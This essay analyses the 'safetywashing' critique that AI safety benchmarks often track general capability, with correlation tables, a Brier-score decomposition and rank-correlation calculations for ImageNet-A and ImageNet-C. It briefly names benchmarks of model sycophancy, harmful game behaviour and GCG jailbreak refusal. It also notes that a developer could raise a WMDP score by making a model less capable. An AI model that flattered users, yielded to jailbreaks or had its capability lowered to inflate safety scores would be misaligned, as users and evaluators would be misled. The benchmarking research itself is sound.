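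One of the twelve capability tests, HellaSwag, uses wrong answers selected by adversarial filtering. ImageNet-A was built with the same kind of filter, but the study counts it as a safety benchmark.

### Which safety benchmarks follow capability

The table gives the main results for chat models, plus two pairs of results for vision models. A positive figure means that more capable models get safer scores.

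| Area | Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with preferences | MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversation | 78.7 |
| Alignment with preferences | Chatbot Arena | Which of two answers users prefer | 62.1 |
| Ethics | ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2 |
| Ethics | MACHIAVELLI | Harmful behaviour in text adventure games | −49.9 |
| Ethics | Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion | −66.8 |
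| Bias | BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not filling gaps with stereotypes | −37.3 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2 |
| Oversight of advanced models | GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 77.7 |
| Static adversarial robustness | ANLI | Text questions written to fool earlier models | 81.5 |
| Static adversarial robustness | AdvGLUE | Text with typos and other alterations | 65.5 |
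| Static adversarial robustness | ImageNet-A (vision) | Photographs that fooled a ResNet-50 | 97.9 |
| Dynamic adversarial robustness | GCG | Refusing harmful requests with a computed suffix | −28.4 |
| Dynamic adversarial robustness | PGD (vision) | Pictures with computed pixel changes | −41.8 |
| Calibration | RMS calibration error | Confidence that matches accuracy | 20.1 (vision 15.2) |
| Calibration | Brier score | Accuracy and confidence together | 95.5 (vision 98.5) |
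| Dangerous knowledge | WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5 |

In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a LessWrong post announcing the results, adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) report that about half of the benchmarks correlated highly with general capability. Ren and colleagues argue that plausible reasoning in advance is a poor way to predict which benchmarks will do so. Only one of two ethics tests had a high correlation, apparently because one tests what a model knows and the other tests how it behaves.

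The two calibration measures explain most clearly how a safety score can absorb capability. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent confident. Let $C$ be the model's confidence in its answer and $a(C)$ the share of answers with that confidence that are correct. For the top answer, the Brier score splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a(C)-C)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[a(C)\,(1-a(C))\big]$$

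The first part of the Brier score is the calibration error. The second part shrinks as the model gets more accurate, even if its calibration stays the same. A model that is always 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time has a Brier score of 0.24, while one that is always 90 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time scores 0.09. Lower is better, so the more accurate model looks better even though both are perfectly calibrated. The RMS calibration error leaves out the second part, and its correlation with accuracy is low.

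Ren and colleagues suggest that a fixed set of difficult inputs is easier to misuse than attacks that adapt, but their jailbreak tests for language models, including GCG, were also largely fixed because they reused attacks made for other models. The difference between these tests and ANLI may instead be what they measure. ANLI has right answers that a more knowledgeable model is more likely to find, while the jailbreak tests measure whether a model refuses to help with something harmful.

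The results also depend more on the type of model than Ren and colleagues suggest when they say that base models do not markedly change the analysis. On ambiguous BBQ questions, the correlation is 30.8 percent for base models and −37.3 percent for chat models. For GCG, the correlations are −61.5 percent for base models and −28.4 percent for chat models. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 40 percent is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0 to 70 percent. Even that range assumes the models are independent, and eight of the 26 are different sizes of Qwen1.5. The 40 percent cutoff is therefore only a rough guide, though this hardly matters for correlations near 80 or 90 percent.

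Ren and colleagues consider WMDP safe from safetywashing because its scores have a strong negative correlation with capability, meaning that more capable models do worse. But a developer could raise a model's score by making it less capable, so readers still need a measure of capability to interpret the score.

### ImageNet-A at 97.9 percent

For vision models, Ren and colleagues measured capability by accuracy on ordinary ImageNet alone. Across 63 models, from small mobile networks to large vision transformers, this accuracy had a 97.9 percent correlation with accuracy on ImageNet-A. They conclude that ImageNet-A may have captured something distinct in earlier models but is now largely indistinguishable from overall performance. They do not give correlations for ImageNet-C or ImageNet-R. They list distribution-shift robustness as an area that may not be separate enough from capability, with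 the ImageNet-A paper as their example. But they also cite AugMix and *The Many Faces of Robustness* as work that improved robustness without necessarily improving general capability.

The result for ImageNet-A is believable, since Taori and colleagues had already found that accuracy on natural shifts mostly follows ordinary accuracy. But it is weaker evidence about general capability, because ImageNet and ImageNet-A both test whether a model can name the object in a photograph, and ImageNet-A's 200 classes are all ImageNet classes. A high correlation shows that models good at one set of photographs are good at the other, but not whether they are also better at reading charts or planning a robot's movements.

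The comparison with PGD, an attack that computes small pixel changes for each picture, has a further weakness. Its correlation of −41.8 percent comes from a different group of 64 networks, nearly all with adversarial training. Fifty-two of them are versions of four ResNet designs, mostly trained against attacks of different strengths. Stronger adversarial training makes a network harder to attack but less accurate on ordinary pictures, so a negative correlation was almost inevitable. Ordinary networks would not have helped much either, because a strong attack reduces the accuracy of nearly all of them to almost zero. The two figures accurately describe two groups of models, but they do not compare the two tests on the same models.

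A commenter on the LessWrong post, nostalgebraist, raised another objection. One of the paper's diagrams is a warning about benchmarks with a high correlation and a high "slope", but the methods section never defines slope, and the two quantities are related. If both scores are rescaled to the same spread, the slope of the usual best-fitting line equals the ordinary correlation. On the original scales, though, slope shows an important difference that a rank correlation does not. ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A both follow ordinary accuracy closely, but above the bend at ResNet-50, scores on ImageNet-A rise much faster than scores on ImageNetV2. A company that wanted an impressive robustness result from a modest improvement would therefore choose ImageNet-A.

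### The same calculation for ImageNet-C

The 2019 ImageNet-C paper reports enough scores to calculate the correlation between clean error and mCE, which neither Ren and colleagues nor Hendrycks and Dietterich published. The table ranks seven of the first networks on both measures, with 1 as the best.

| Network | Clean error (%) | Rank | mCE | Rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
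| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 1 | 76.7 | 1 | 0 |
| VGG-19 with BN | 25.8 | 2 | 81.6 | 2 | 0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 3 | 88.9 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 4 | 84.7 | 3 | 1 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 5 | 93.5 | 5 | 0 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8 | 6 | 104.4 | 7 | 1 |
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 7 | 100.0 | 6 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\times 4}{7\times(49-1)}\approx 0.93$$

By the standard of the safetywashing paper, mCE was already a capability measure in 2019, at least for these networks. But the result depends heavily on which models are compared. The next table repeats the calculation for other groups of models, using their published scores and giving tied models the average of their ranks. A positive figure always means that models with better ordinary ImageNet accuracy also do better on the robustness score.

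| Models | Robustness score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The seven early networks | mCE | 0.93 |
| The same seven with two DenseNets and two ResNeXts | mCE | 0.97 |
| Nine ResNet-50s that differ in training or added modules | mCE | 0.28 |
| The same nine | ImageNet-R accuracy | −0.03 |
| Eight of the nine | ImageNet-A accuracy | 0.85 |
| Five zero-shot models from Google and Meta, 2021 to 2025 | ImageNet-A accuracy | −0.50 |

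With so few models, these figures are imprecise. Leaving out the one adversarially trained ResNet-50, for example, lowers the 0.28 to about −0.04. But the first three rows differ because the early networks vary widely in ordinary accuracy, and the better ones are better at almost everything, whereas the nine ResNet-50s share a basic design. Most of the ResNet-50s differ in methods that researchers chose to improve robustness, so their mCE can vary while ordinary accuracy stays nearly constant. ImageNet-C therefore mostly tracks capability when people use it to compare whatever models exist, but it can measure something else when they compare training methods on one network, as Hendrycks's own leaderboard does.

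ImageNet-A is less distinct from general capability, because its correlation with capability stays high even when the basic network is fixed. Most of the eight scores are within a few points of zero, so this result only weakly supports the 97.9 percent figure.

The last row points the other way, probably for a different reason. The five zero-shot models differ by 7 points on ImageNet-A but by only 1.3 points on ordinary ImageNet, where wrong labels and years of tuning have made small differences hard to interpret. Perception Encoder may well be more capable than BASIC in ways that ordinary ImageNet accuracy no longer reflects. A low correlation can therefore mean either that a safety score measures something distinct or that the capability score no longer distinguishes between models.

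Other results published in 2025 give mixed evidence, though nobody collected them to test this claim. In the EPFL comparison of OpenCLIP with four general-purpose models, the five models rank in the same order on ImageNet, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. But with linear classifiers, Perception Encoder is slightly better than DINOv3 on ordinary ImageNet and worse on ImageNet-C.

### Scores that subtract accuracy

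Hendrycks and Dietterich's relative mCE subtracts a network's error on clean images from its error on corrupted ones, so it measures only the accuracy lost to corruption. This removes one way that general capability affects the score, but a more capable model can still score better because it also loses less accuracy when images are corrupted. For the seven early networks, the rank correlation between relative mCE and clean error is −0.11. Adding the two DenseNets and two ResNeXts raises it to 0.69, because these newer networks were more accurate on clean images and also lost less accuracy to corruption.

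Effective robustness, a model's height above the accuracy line, is a stricter control. It should have almost no correlation with ordinary accuracy among the standard models used to fit the line, because the fit removes the trend. The two can rise together again when the comparison includes models with extra training data, since training on large private collections tends to produce models that are both more accurate and above the line.

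Ren and colleagues doubt that such controls last. They argue that researchers agree on a careful way to use a benchmark, then drop the precaution once the benchmark becomes popular, because a plain score is easier to improve. Their example is corruption robustness, where they say later work, including the CLIP paper, moved away from the 2019 paper's controlled scores. Citing the CLIP paper is hard to defend, because Radford and colleagues measured effective robustness and compared CLIP with a ResNet-101 of equal ImageNet accuracy. Later practices, such as Perception Encoder's plain six-set average and the copied Papers with Code lists, are better examples.

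*Safetywashing* favors building the control for general capability into the score, as RMS calibration error does, so that researchers don't have to apply it separately. This is difficult for image classifiers because relative mCE and effective robustness can both improve just because a model gets worse on ordinary pictures.

### Whether a correlated score still matters

A hospital choosing scanner software has no reason to care whether the more reliable option came from safety research or from a larger training set. Similarly, a car that recognizes pedestrians in fog prevents injuries however closely accuracy in fog correlates with ordinary accuracy. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) supports this view, although it does not discuss the safetywashing paper. It argues for judging every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits instead of drawing arbitrary lines between kinds of work, and it cites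 Hendrycks and Dietterich's paper as an example of technical safety research.

Ren and colleagues do not deny that a property correlated with capability can matter, but they question whether gains in it should be credited as safety progress and whether safety researchers should spend effort on it. If a problem shrinks as models grow, they argue, companies will mostly solve it for their own reasons, and safety researchers can do more good on problems that persist or get worse, such as sycophancy. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* advises researchers to focus on problems that scale does not solve. Ren and colleagues add that greater capability also brings more dangerous knowledge, so fewer accidents do not necessarily mean less risk overall.

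The history of ImageNet-A supports the safetywashing critique's prediction quite well. The best scores rose above 90 percent between 2019 and 2025, and much of the progress came from larger models and larger image datasets. Six years of work on methods specific to ImageNet-A would probably have added little.

The prediction holds less well for photographs of household objects, where the gap in accuracy between Europe and Africa grew as models improved. Average accuracy can rise with capability while one group of users falls further behind, so a benchmark's high overall correlation with capability would be a poor reason to rely on scaling to fix such a problem.

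A rule against any gain in capability would also exclude useful work such as AugMix, which improved a ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary photographs as well as damaged ones. Hendrycks and Mazeika's milder advice, to improve safety by more than capability, would allow AugMix, but their stricter advice, to avoid general capability gains, might not. Yet a method that also improves ordinary accuracy is much more likely to be used in working systems than one that lowers it.
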